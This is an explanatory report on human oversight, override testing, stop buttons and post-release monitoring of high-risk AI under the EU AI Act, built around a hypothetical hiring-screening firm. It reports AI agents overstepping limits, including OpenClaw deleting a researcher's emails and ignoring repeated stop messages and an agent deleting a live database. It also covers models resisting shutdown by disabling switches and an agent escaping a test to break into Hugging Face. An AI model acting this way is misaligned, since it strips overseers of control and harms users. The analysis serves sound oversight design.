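| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums done by the applicants people hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums done by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
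| Units repaid by the applicants people lent to | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Units repaid by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

The advice still influenced whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and male professionals favoured men when they used the generic one. The generic AI also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. They thus ignored much of the generic AI's useful advice but still adopted some of its bias. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one and rated the two as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which one they were using. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it.

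*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, concludes that it showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Article 14 mentions only automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that this emphasis may lead providers to encourage too much correction, which also harms applicants.

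The experiment has weaknesses. Guessing from a stranger's age and income how many sums they can do is an odd task, and only a few euros depended on it. The researchers did not test their models on a separate group of applicants, so they may have overstated the AI's advantage over the professionals. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

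A 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues found much stronger reliance on AI. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations. People who had no AI, or a neutral one, chose white, black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Some people followed the AI's bias even though they thought its recommendations were poor.

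It is unclear why the two experiments differ so much. The Joint Research Centre showed its participants exactly how the AI weighed gender and nationality, which may have made them wary. The screening company can't tell from either result whether its own recruiters will trust the ranking too much or too little.

Expertise doesn't reliably protect reviewers from being misled by a system's wrong suggestions. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

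### Green's case against oversight rules

In 2022, the researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. Green also argued that the policies can legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who checks the output, who may then get the blame. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review.

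Some evidence supports the claim about legitimacy. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to accept AI, but only limited evidence that it reduces the risks. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which 292 students predicted how well other people had done in a maths test. Adding a human to the automated system made the students more willing to use it, but made the decisions less accurate. The screening company's promise that a recruiter approves every rejection may reassure applicants in the same way, and the promise is true even though the recruiter spends four seconds on each one.

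Some of Green's opponents reply that accuracy isn't the only purpose of human oversight. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness under the AI Act, calls human involvement "a normative and political choice", which a society might make even if machines could do the overseeing. An applicant with an unusual history may reasonably want a person to consider it, whether or not that person predicts job performance better than software. This is a good reason for real review, but it does little to defend a recruiter who doesn't consider applicants' histories.

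Other research suggests that Green is too pessimistic about what people can do. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused a risk tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had heard the calls and read the files, whereas the Joint Research Centre's professionals saw only the facts that the AI had used. Reviewers are probably much more likely to catch a system's mistakes when they have information it lacks. A recruiter, for example, may be able to phone an applicant or may know that the warehouse will train people to drive a forklift.

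Green's proposal also concerns governments, which can decide not to use an algorithm. If the EU dropped the oversight rule for hiring tools and changed nothing else, many employers would keep using the tools to rank applicants but stop reviewing the results. But none of these objections weakens Green's demand for evidence. A company that relies on reviewers to make its system acceptable should be able to show that they catch its mistakes.

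### Testing whether the override works

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe two ways to gather that evidence in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*. An auditor can work through a checklist, checking for instance whether the overseer has been trained and whether a stop button exists. This takes little effort, but a system can pass every check even if the oversight achieves nothing. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. This produces real evidence, but it takes time and expertise, and the results may not apply to another workplace or to the next version of the system. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment where a checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as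 compliant.

The EDPS checklist is more demanding than most because many of its items call for measurements. The EDPS presents it as a tool for self-assessment, not a test of legal compliance. The screening company can draw four useful tests from it.

**Planted errors** are wrong outputs that a tester inserts to count how many the reviewers catch. The EDPS recommends doing this regularly wherever it can't harm anyone, and recording accuracy and speed each time. AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode that the provider builds and the deployer switches on only in a test environment, because a planted error in live use could lead to a wrong decision. But reviewers who know they are being tested will pay more attention than usual.

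The screening company can avoid both problems with invented applicants. It places a well-qualified invented applicant in the live queue, gives them a low rank with a false reason, and blocks emails to them. It should tell recruiters that some applicants are invented, but not which ones. It should also plant some who deserve their low rank, or recruiters may learn to promote anyone who looks planted.

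Two planted errors per employer per month give 80 results a month across the company, but only 24 a year for each employer. If recruiters catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Planting more errors would give quicker results, but recruiters who see one every morning become more watchful than usual.

**Time to decide.** The EDPS recommends measuring operators' average reaction time and limiting their workload per shift. The average can hide rushed approvals, since one application left open over lunch can offset dozens approved in four seconds. The share of approvals made in under, say, 15 seconds is more informative. Some quick approvals will be reasonable, such as confirming the rejection of an applicant for a driving job who has no driving licence, so a high share is a reason to look further. A long review time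 is weak evidence that the operator reviewed the application carefully.

**Justified overrides.** The EDPS suggests tracking how often people override the system, but the rate alone can't show whether the overrides were justified. Suppose two teams of recruiters each review 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are faulty, and each team overrides 600.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions before review | 500 | 500 |
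| Overrides of faulty decisions | 400 | 100 |
| Overrides of sound decisions | 200 | 500 |
| Faulty decisions after review | 300 | 900 |

Both teams have an override rate of 6%. Team A removes two fifths of the faults, while Team B leaves the employers with more faults than they would have had without any review. If p is the share of faulty decisions, c the share of those that reviewers correct, and f the share of sound decisions that they wrongly override, review reduces the number of faults only when

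pc > (1 − p)f

When 5% of a system's decisions are faulty, reviewers who catch 80% of the faults reduce the total number of mistakes only if they override less than 4.2% of sound decisions. When 1% are faulty, the limit falls to 0.8%, so reviewers can more easily make a more accurate system worse. The formula counts every mistake equally, but an unnecessary interview takes an hour of an employer's time, while a wrongful rejection may deprive someone of a job. The company can therefore reasonably tolerate more unjustified overrides in applicants' favour.

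Someone still has to decide which overrides were justified. A second recruiter can judge a random selection of cases without seeing the rank or the first recruiter's decision. The selection should include approvals as well as overrides, because the faults recruiters missed are all among the approvals. Two recruiters may disagree about an applicant in good faith, and Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that anyone can identify the correct outcome for many such decisions. Planted errors avoid this difficulty because the tester knows the right answer.

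**Authority to disagree.** The EDPS asks whether operators' job descriptions say they may override the system, whether they can halt it without fear of reprisal, and whether there is a procedure for settling disagreements. Its 2025 paper gives an example of oversight without such power. After exams were cancelled in 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades, and its external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

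A written right to override may mean little if it is awkward to use. If approving takes one click and overriding takes a written explanation to a manager, tired recruiters will approve. The company can ask for a short reason in both cases, or in neither. It can also count how often managers undo overrides. If managers at one employer undo nearly all of them, the recruiters there have no real authority, even if their job descriptions grant it. Asking recruiters anonymously may reveal pressure that the logs don't record.

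### What the developer can build

The screening company can build all the powers in point (d), and an authority can reasonably expect them to work every time. The company can also show recruiters the CV before the rank, so that they form their own view first. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced over-reliance, but people liked the most effective designs least. An employer comparing two products might well choose the one that is easier to use.

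Software can enforce some review time by limiting how fast people approve decisions. If each recruiter can approve at most 20 rejections an hour, 60 rejections take three hours instead of four minutes. The recruiter may spend most of that time on something else, but no longer gains anything by rushing.

The company can't supply the recruiter's judgement or willingness to contradict a manager, and the employer decides how many hours to set aside for reviews. The company can make good oversight possible by stating how much time a review needs, providing the planted cases and giving each employer its own results. It could also make a minimum review time a condition of the contract.

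The fairest standard for the provider is a test before release. Recruiters from several employers, with the training and the three minutes per application that the instructions recommend, review applications with planted errors. The provider publishes the share of errors they catch and the share of sound decisions they override. If the recruiters still miss most of the errors, the design is at fault and the provider should not present human review as a safeguard. If they catch most of them, but one employer's staff later miss most errors while spending four seconds on each application, that employer has failed in its duty under Article 26.

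## Stopping a running system

An override corrects one decision. If a fault makes the screening system send the wrong email to hundreds of applicants, recruiters can't correct each email individually, so somebody has to stop the system. Point (e) of Article 14 covers this case.

### What the stop button has to do

Under point (e), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The procedure must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state or say how quickly the system must reach one, so the provider has to work out both.

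These overseers work for the employers, but the software runs on the screening company's servers. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget says that companies which buy AI as a hosted service want to be able to "pull the plug" but can't, because the system isn't on their premises. The screening company therefore has to build the stop button into its product, and one employer should be able to stop the screening for its own vacancies without stopping it for the other 39. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells a control that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account.

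Factories have used emergency stops for decades. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes an immediate stop, which cuts power to the moving parts, from a controlled stop, which uses power to bring them to rest and then cuts it. The controlled stop is sometimes faster, because a heavy drum may spin for a minute after the power is cut, while its motor could brake it in seconds. Another standard, ISO 13850, requires the emergency stop to override all other machine functions. Under that standard, resetting the button must not restart the machine, and the button cannot be used as a substitute for safety guards.

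Most of this carries over to software. An immediate stop kills the agent's program even if it is partway through a task. Suppose the screening agent books an interview by writing the time in the recruiter's calendar and then emailing the applicant. If the stop comes between the two steps, the recruiter will wait for an applicant who doesn't know about the interview. A controlled stop lets the agent finish the booking but start nothing else, and kills it after ten seconds whether or not it has finished. The time limit matters because a faulty agent may never finish, and ordinary code should track the time rather than the agent.

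### Four things to stop

| What is running | How the company stops it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Refuse all further requests to the model's supplier | The model keeps drafting emails and choosing actions |
| The agent's process | Kill the program and every program it has started | A script written by the model carries on without it |
| The credentials | Revoke the tokens at the services that accept them | A surviving copy can still send and book |
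| Actions already sent | Cancel them in the mail queue and the calendar | Emails go out after the agent has stopped |

Stopping the model's output is the easiest of these and often achieves the least. A script that deletes files in a loop, for example, can keep running after the model that wrote it has stopped. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, the help page for the agent that deleted a Meta researcher's emails, gives a separate command for stopping background processes. However, the user has to ask the agent to run that command, which is unreliable if the agent is malfunctioning.

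Revoking credentials cuts off programs that the company failed to kill or didn't know about, and MuleSoft's product blocks credentials for this reason. But some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether it has been revoked. The screening company's tokens expire after an hour, so a stray process could keep using such a service for most of an hour. The company needs to know which of its suppliers work this way and have another way to close the account.

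### Why a message is not a stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had followed this routine for weeks on a small test inbox, but it began deleting emails from Yue's real inbox without waiting for approval.

Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, reproduces Yue's account and describes the screenshots. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and ran to the computer hosting it. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing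 a Bomb'*, Yue later told the agent that it had stopped only when every process on that machine was dead. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Yue lost more than 200 emails.

Yue attributes the lost instruction to compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary apparently left out the instruction to ask first, so the model no longer received it. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out that nobody has published the session's logs, so this remains Yue's account. It is plausible, and would explain why the agent behaved well for weeks on a small inbox but failed on the large one. A developer can have the software reinsert such an instruction after every summary,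 though withholding permission to delete is safer.

The stop messages probably failed for a different reason. OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, which describes a later version than Yue may have had, explains what happens to an ordinary message that arrives while the agent is working:

1. The model asks for one or more tool calls, such as deleting a batch of emails.
2. OpenClaw carries out the whole batch. A new message does not interrupt it.
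3. OpenClaw then adds the waiting message to the text that the model receives next.
4. The model produces its next step, which may or may not be to stop.

The message therefore arrives late, and because it is only more text for the model to read, the model may fail to follow it. OpenClaw Playbook, a commercial guide, describes an earlier default that was worse for stopping an agent, because it held new messages and delivered them together after the run had ended. An agent told to stop deleting would have received the message only after it had finished.

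OpenClaw also has a real stop function, ordinary code that aborts the run when it recognises certain phrases. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to those phrases, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes don't mention Yue, but all three of Yue's commands are now on the help page's list. The phrase must be the entire message, so "stop deleting my email", which isn't on the list, would not stop the run. There is a good argument for a stop button, since users shouldn't have to remember the correct wording while their email is being deleted.

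Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, and one method Semafor mentions is disabling the switch. The stop therefore has to run through something the agent can't change. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its operators out. The screening company can guard against this by keeping the password for the stop on a separate system that the agent can't access.

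### How much damage a stop allows

Even a good stop takes time, and the agent keeps acting until it works. The number of actions that get through is at most

D = r × t + q

where r is the number of actions per minute, t is the time in minutes until the agent can no longer act, and q is the number of actions already in progress somewhere else.

If an agent sends 40 emails a minute and stopping it takes 30 seconds, it can send 20 emails before it stops. If another five are waiting at the mail provider, 25 go out. Halving the stop time to 15 seconds reduces the total to 15. Keeping the 30-second stop but limiting the agent to four emails a minute reduces it to seven.

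The 30 seconds start when somebody presses the button. If nobody notices a fault for ten minutes, the system will already have been running with it for at least that long.

| Design | Calculation | Emails that go out |
|---|---|---|
| 40 a minute, 30-second stop | 40 × 10.5 + 5 | 425 |
| 40 a minute, 5-second stop | 40 × 10.08 + 5 | about 408 |
| 4 a minute, 30-second stop | 4 × 10.5 + 5 | 47 |

A much faster stop button prevents about 17 emails, while the rate cap prevents 378. The cap also barely slows normal use. The system's 10,000 emails a month come to about one a minute during working hours, well below the cap of four a minute. If a recruiter approves 60 emails at once, the last one goes out 15 minutes later. The existing cap of 60 emails a day per employer protects each employer, but across all 40 employers it would still let a runaway agent send 2,400 emails in an hour.

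The other way to save a lot of time is to notice the problem sooner. The commentator Alex Goryachev (2026) reports that, in September, OpenAI described a process in which automated alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who have 30 minutes to verify them. The company eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An agent sending 40 emails a minute would send 1,200 in those 30 minutes. Automatic stops sometimes go off by mistake, so they suit systems that can pause without much harm. The screening company could safely let code stop the agent whenever it tries to send more than, say, ten emails in a minute.

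The last term, q, is easy to overlook. If the company holds every email for an hour before sending it, a stop that also freezes the held emails can prevent nearly all of the damage. If the stop reaches only the agent, an agent writing 40 emails a minute may have left 2,400 in the queue, and they will all go out over the next hour.

The formula counts actions, but some actions do far more harm than others. The agent at PocketOS deleted a live database in nine seconds with a single request, so a stop button would not have helped. A bulk command that deletes 100 emails should count as 100 actions. For a trading system, money is a better measure. RiskTemplate's *AI Kill Switch* (2026), a guide from a seller of compliance templates, describes a software update that Knight Capital, a US broker, installed on 1 August 2012. The faulty system made some four million trades in about 45 minutes, and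 the US Securities and Exchange Commission later put the loss at more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which spread the fault to those servers.

### When stopping does harm

After a stop, employers using the screening company still have vacancies to fill, and applicants still have deadlines to meet. In a reasonable safe state, the agent would send, rank and book nothing, but the application form would stay open and the log would keep recording. Recruiters would see the applications in order of arrival and a list of interviews due in the next few days, with any half-finished booking marked so that they could phone the applicant. Applicants will rarely miss out on a job because of a few hours' delay, but some vacancies will have closed after a week, so the instructions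 should state when employers have to start working through the applications by hand.

Often only part of the system needs to stop. If the emails are wrong but the ranking is sound, the company can block the email tool and leave the rest running.

Halting some systems is dangerous. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway isn't in a safe state, and it is safer driving on to the hard shoulder. A trading firm that switches everything off still owns whatever its software has bought, and the price can fall while the firm works out what it holds. Its safe state probably involves cancelling open orders at once and leaving people able to sell. A hospital that uses software to monitor patients' heart rates needs nurses or a simpler alarm to take over before the software shuts down.

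In each case, the safe state depends on an alternative that works without the AI, and the deployer usually has to maintain that alternative. A provider can specify that recruiters take over when a hiring system is stopped. But if an employer has dismissed most of its recruiters because the system does their work, stopping it leaves applications unread, and the manager on duty will be reluctant to do so.

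### Rehearsing a stop

RiskTemplate argues that the important question is whether a company has decided who can shut a system down, when they should do it and what happens next. Knight Capital's staff had to work this out while losing $10 million a minute. A written procedure would have helped, but only a rehearsal shows whether the procedure works. The screening company could rehearse as follows:

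1. Run a copy of the system with invented applicants and a mail server that delivers nothing, at the highest rate the caps allow.
2. Stop it at an awkward moment, such as halfway through a booking or just after the agent has started a background job.
3. Note when the last action reached the mail server and the calendar, using their records and not the agent's.
4. Try the agent's old credentials, which should no longer work.
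5. Check the safe state, including the application form and the half-finished booking.
6. Restart the system and make sure that it doesn't send everything in the old queue.

The value of t should be the slowest result, because an average can hide a stop that took four minutes. Developers can automate these steps and run them after every change to the software. By the rule of three, 60 successful stops in a row are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 5%, so a company that wants to rely on the button needs a few hundred successful stops at varied moments.

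Staff also need practice. Twice a year, the company could start a harmless fault in the test copy without warning and time how long it takes someone to notice it, decide to act and press the stop button. It should choose an evening when the engineer who knows the system best is away, and expect at least one person to try to stop the system from a phone. Stopping the live system occasionally is also worthwhile, perhaps for one employer, by agreement, at a quiet hour, because the test copy may differ from the live one in some setting that nobody has thought about, as Anthropic found when its supposedly isolated tests had an open internet connection.

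### The AI Kill Switch Act

Some members of the U.S. Congress want the government to be able to order AI systems stopped. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Under the text Lieu published, which is dated ten days earlier, the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to make rules for the largest AI companies. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

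The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer it to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Outside structured testing, four kinds of event count as a "covered incident":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
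- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If the department determines that an incident has occurred, it could order a proportionate response after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down or moving the work that depends on it to a backup. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, so the drafters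 evidently recognised that a shutdown can do harm.

The text of the House AI "kill switch" bill sets maximum fines of $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation and $20 million for each day of violating the emergency provisions. A company that defied an emergency order for ten days could therefore owe $200 million. Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* instead reports a maximum fine of $20 million per violation.

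The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, wants it passed in the "lame duck" session, before the new Congress meets in January. Otherwise the bill lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

### What can be shut off, by whom and when

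*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes ways to stop an AI system at several levels, from chips and data centres up to networks and software. The owner at each level has the technical power to act, but may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. Interventions at each level can be narrow, such as disconnecting one chip, or broad, such as disconnecting an entire data centre. Broader interventions disrupt more people who have nothing to do with the incident.

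The right way to stop a system depends on what has gone wrong. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can close the criminal's account or block their internet address. An agent that has escaped from its test environment without its operator's knowledge may be running on someone else's computers, and stopping it could require a cloud company and a network operator to act together. Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to establish the source of the incident, the least disruptive way to stop it, who controls that method, and how to verify that it worked.

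The bill addresses the last of these fairly well, because the department would have to check compliance by audit, inspection or similar means. It addresses ownership less well, because its emergency orders go to the company that offers the AI system, which may have no control over the computers an escaped agent is running on.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published on the law and national security site Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who decides on a shutdown, what it covers and when it is justified. The US government has already caused a shutdown without such rules. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic can't check its users' nationalities on that scale, so the models in effect went offline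 worldwide. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, writing about the order in Lawfare, argued that the government has enormous power over such models and no coherent legal standard for using it.

The bill would be an improvement on that episode because it names the official who decides, lists the incidents that justify an order and provides for appeals. But its definition of a loss-of-control scenario is very broad. An agent that deletes a customer's database to fix a login problem has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended, and few people would want a national shutdown in response.

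The definition may also be too narrow to cover serious incidents that begin in testing. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast notes that the break-in began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties. OpenAI could therefore argue that the incident falls outside the bill. The department could reply that a test stops being structured when the agent leaves it, though the text doesn't settle this.

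Timing limits what any government order can do. Most of the damage in the cases above happened within an hour, and a report that arrives two weeks later can only help prevent a repeat. In fast incidents, the company's own stop mechanism has to limit the damage.

The screening company earns far too little for the bill to cover it, but the bill might cover the supplier of its language model. If the department ordered that supplier to shut the model down, the screening system would lose it in the middle of its work, perhaps with little notice and without any recruiter having stopped the system. The screening company can prepare by cutting the connection to the supplier during a rehearsal and checking that the system still reaches its safe state.

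## Keeping limits in force after release

A successful rehearsal shows that the stop button worked on that day with that version of the software. The screening company will sell its system for years, and the system can start failing its tests even if nobody at the company makes a mistake.

### How a system drifts away from its tests

New users can raise the failure rate without any change to the software. Suppose the system misreads 1% of ordinary CVs and 8% of CVs with foreign qualifications. If 5% of applicants have foreign qualifications, it misreads about 1.4% of all CVs. If a hospital group that recruits abroad becomes a customer and that share rises to 30%, the system misreads 3.1%.

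Changes to the documents a system reads can have a similar effect. In the advice chatbot that Paul and Nandy tested, the share of answers with made-up content more than doubled in six weeks as the company rebuilt its document collection. The screening system reads job descriptions, which employers can rewrite at any time.

The company also edits its own instructions. An engineer might add "prefer recent experience" at one employer's request, and everyone who has taken a career break would then rank lower at all 40 employers.

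The largest change usually comes from the language model's supplier. Suppliers often sell a model under both a dated name, which always refers to the same version, and a general name, which refers to the newest version. A company that uses the general name may suddenly find its product running on a model it has never tested. If it uses the dated name, it can decide when to switch, until the supplier withdraws the old version.

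Small losses add up over successive updates. If each of ten updates lowers the system's resistance to hidden instructions by 0.4 percentage points, no single drop looks alarming, but together they reduce resistance from the documented 97% to 93%, below the system's 95% threshold. The company should therefore compare each new version with the one it originally assessed.

### A monitoring procedure for the screening system

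The company could monitor the system as follows. The numbers are illustrative, and it should fix its own before it sees any results.

| What the company measures | How often | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of the instructions and cutoffs, and the model's dated name | Hourly | Any change nobody approved | Pause ranking and restore the approved version |
| Share of 500 CVs with hidden instructions that gain nothing | Before each release, and monthly | Below 95% | Block the release or roll back |
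| False statements in 300 randomly chosen draft emails | Monthly | Four or more | Retest with new cases |
| Results of 1,000 paired CVs | Before each change of model or instructions, and quarterly | z above 2 in either direction | Retest with new CVs |
| Each employer's impact ratio over the past four months | Monthly | Below 0.8, with z above 2 | Trace the gap through the stages of selection |
| A new employer's first 60 rankings, read by a person | Once | A serious misreading | Rank by hand until engineers find the cause |
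| Rejection emails without a recorded approval | Daily | One | Stop all rejection emails |

A single case sets off the last trigger because ordinary code enforces that limit. The email trigger has to allow for chance. If 0.5% of drafts normally contain a false statement, a sample of 300 will contain 1.5 such drafts on average, and will reach four by chance about one month in 15. If the true rate rises to 2%, the sample will reach four about 85% of the time. Reading 300 drafts takes about ten hours.

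Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the company tests 40 employers and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect two false alarms per round. Retesting on fresh data before acting cuts that to one every ten rounds. Waiting for a retest is acceptable for a statistical warning, but not when a rejection has already gone out without approval.

A rollback returns the system to an earlier version. This works well after a bad edit to the instructions, but it doesn't help if the problem comes from a new group of applicants, and it may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the earlier model. The company can reduce the need for rollbacks by running a new model alongside the old one for a month, on the same applications, without letting the new one rank or email anyone. It can then switch two employers to the new model before the other 38.

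Withdrawal means taking the system, or part of it, out of use. The company should write down in advance what would trigger it, for example a retest confirming that the ranking disadvantages women when no earlier version does better. It should also name who decides, because sales staff may object to withdrawal during an incident.

### Monitoring and serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, and to use the data to judge whether the system still complies. The provider can't just wait for complaints, which rejected applicants seldom know enough to make. It must also write a monitoring plan, which becomes part of the technical documentation. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows small and medium-sized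 companies to submit that documentation in a simplified form.

Where relevant, the provider also has to analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. Many applicants now write their CVs with a chatbot, so the screening company might check whether its ranking favours those CVs. Some of the other data it needs, such as who got an interview, belongs to the employers. Article 26 requires deployers to pass on relevant information but doesn't specify what that includes, so the contract should list it.

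Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if a system directly or indirectly causes one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights

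For a hiring tool, the last is by far the most likely, because those duties include the ban on discrimination.

The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

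It is hard to say when a company becomes aware of discrimination. Suppose the supermarket's impact ratio falls to 0.73, a retest confirms the gap, and the gap closes when the system ignores career breaks. The 0.73 result justifies only a suspicion, and a link to the system becomes likely only after the career-break test. A cautious company would count its 15 days from the day it saw the 0.73 result. Even then, the authority would hear of the problem months after it began, because calculating the ratio takes months of applications.

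Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before it alters the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The screening company should therefore save an exact copy of the faulty version, tell the authority and then roll back.

According to Orrick, providers that the EU's AI Office exclusively supervises report to it instead of a national authority. These include companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model. If the language model's supplier launched a rival hiring tool, it would report to the AI Office, while the screening company would still report to national authorities.

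### When a change counts as a substantial modification

A provider must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for establishing that its system meets the requirements, after any substantial modification. A modification is substantial if it is unforeseen and affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. For a hiring tool, a new assessment takes staff time but needs no outside approval.

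Because foreseen changes don't count, the company should plan for them. In its first assessment, it could state that it will replace the language model about twice a year and list the tests and thresholds each replacement must meet. Article 43 expressly allows such planned changes for systems that continue to learn after release. The general definition suggests the same approach works for other systems, though an authority might reject a plan so vague that it covers any model from any supplier.

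| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions | No |
| A new version of the model that the plan covers and that passes every test | Probably not |
| An unplanned switch to another supplier, after which resistance to hidden instructions falls to 93% | Very probably |
| Using the ranking to choose whom to dismiss | Yes, because the purpose is new |
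| An unplanned change that makes the ranking fairer | Unclear, since compliance is "affected" but improves |

The last row matters most for companies that want to avoid a new assessment. If improvements trigger one, the law makes correcting a bias more expensive than leaving it alone.

### The exemption for systems already on the market

That problem is worse for systems that reach the market before 2 December 2027, which stay exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas, the amended rule lets a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit of a given type and model before that date keep selling more units without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. The screening company could sign up one employer in November 2027 and sell the same design to new employers in 2031 under the same exemption.

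The exemption rewards companies for releasing early and then changing as little as possible. An exempt provider that discovers a bias might lose the exemption if it corrects the bias. It also has less reason to look for bias, because the exemption appears to free it from Articles 72 and 73 along with the other duties. Discrimination and data protection law still apply.

The Act's original preamble says that "significant change" means in substance the same as a substantial modification. This is of limited help for exempt systems, because whether a modification is substantial depends on what was foreseen in the original assessment, and exempt systems never had one.

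Some exemption is defensible, because companies built these products before the rules existed, and forcing them all to comply on one day could remove working systems from the market. But the exemption has no end date for private customers, whereas systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A similar deadline for everyone would have kept most of the benefit and removed the incentive to leave old systems unchanged.

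The exemption will probably last longest for simple scoring programs that run unchanged for a decade. The screening company's supplier will withdraw the underlying model long before a decade has passed. An employer's lawyers may also refuse a product whose main legal advantage is its lack of updates.

### Reporting deadlines in California and New York

California's SB 53 sets a 15-day deadline for reporting "critical safety incidents", and New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

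| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
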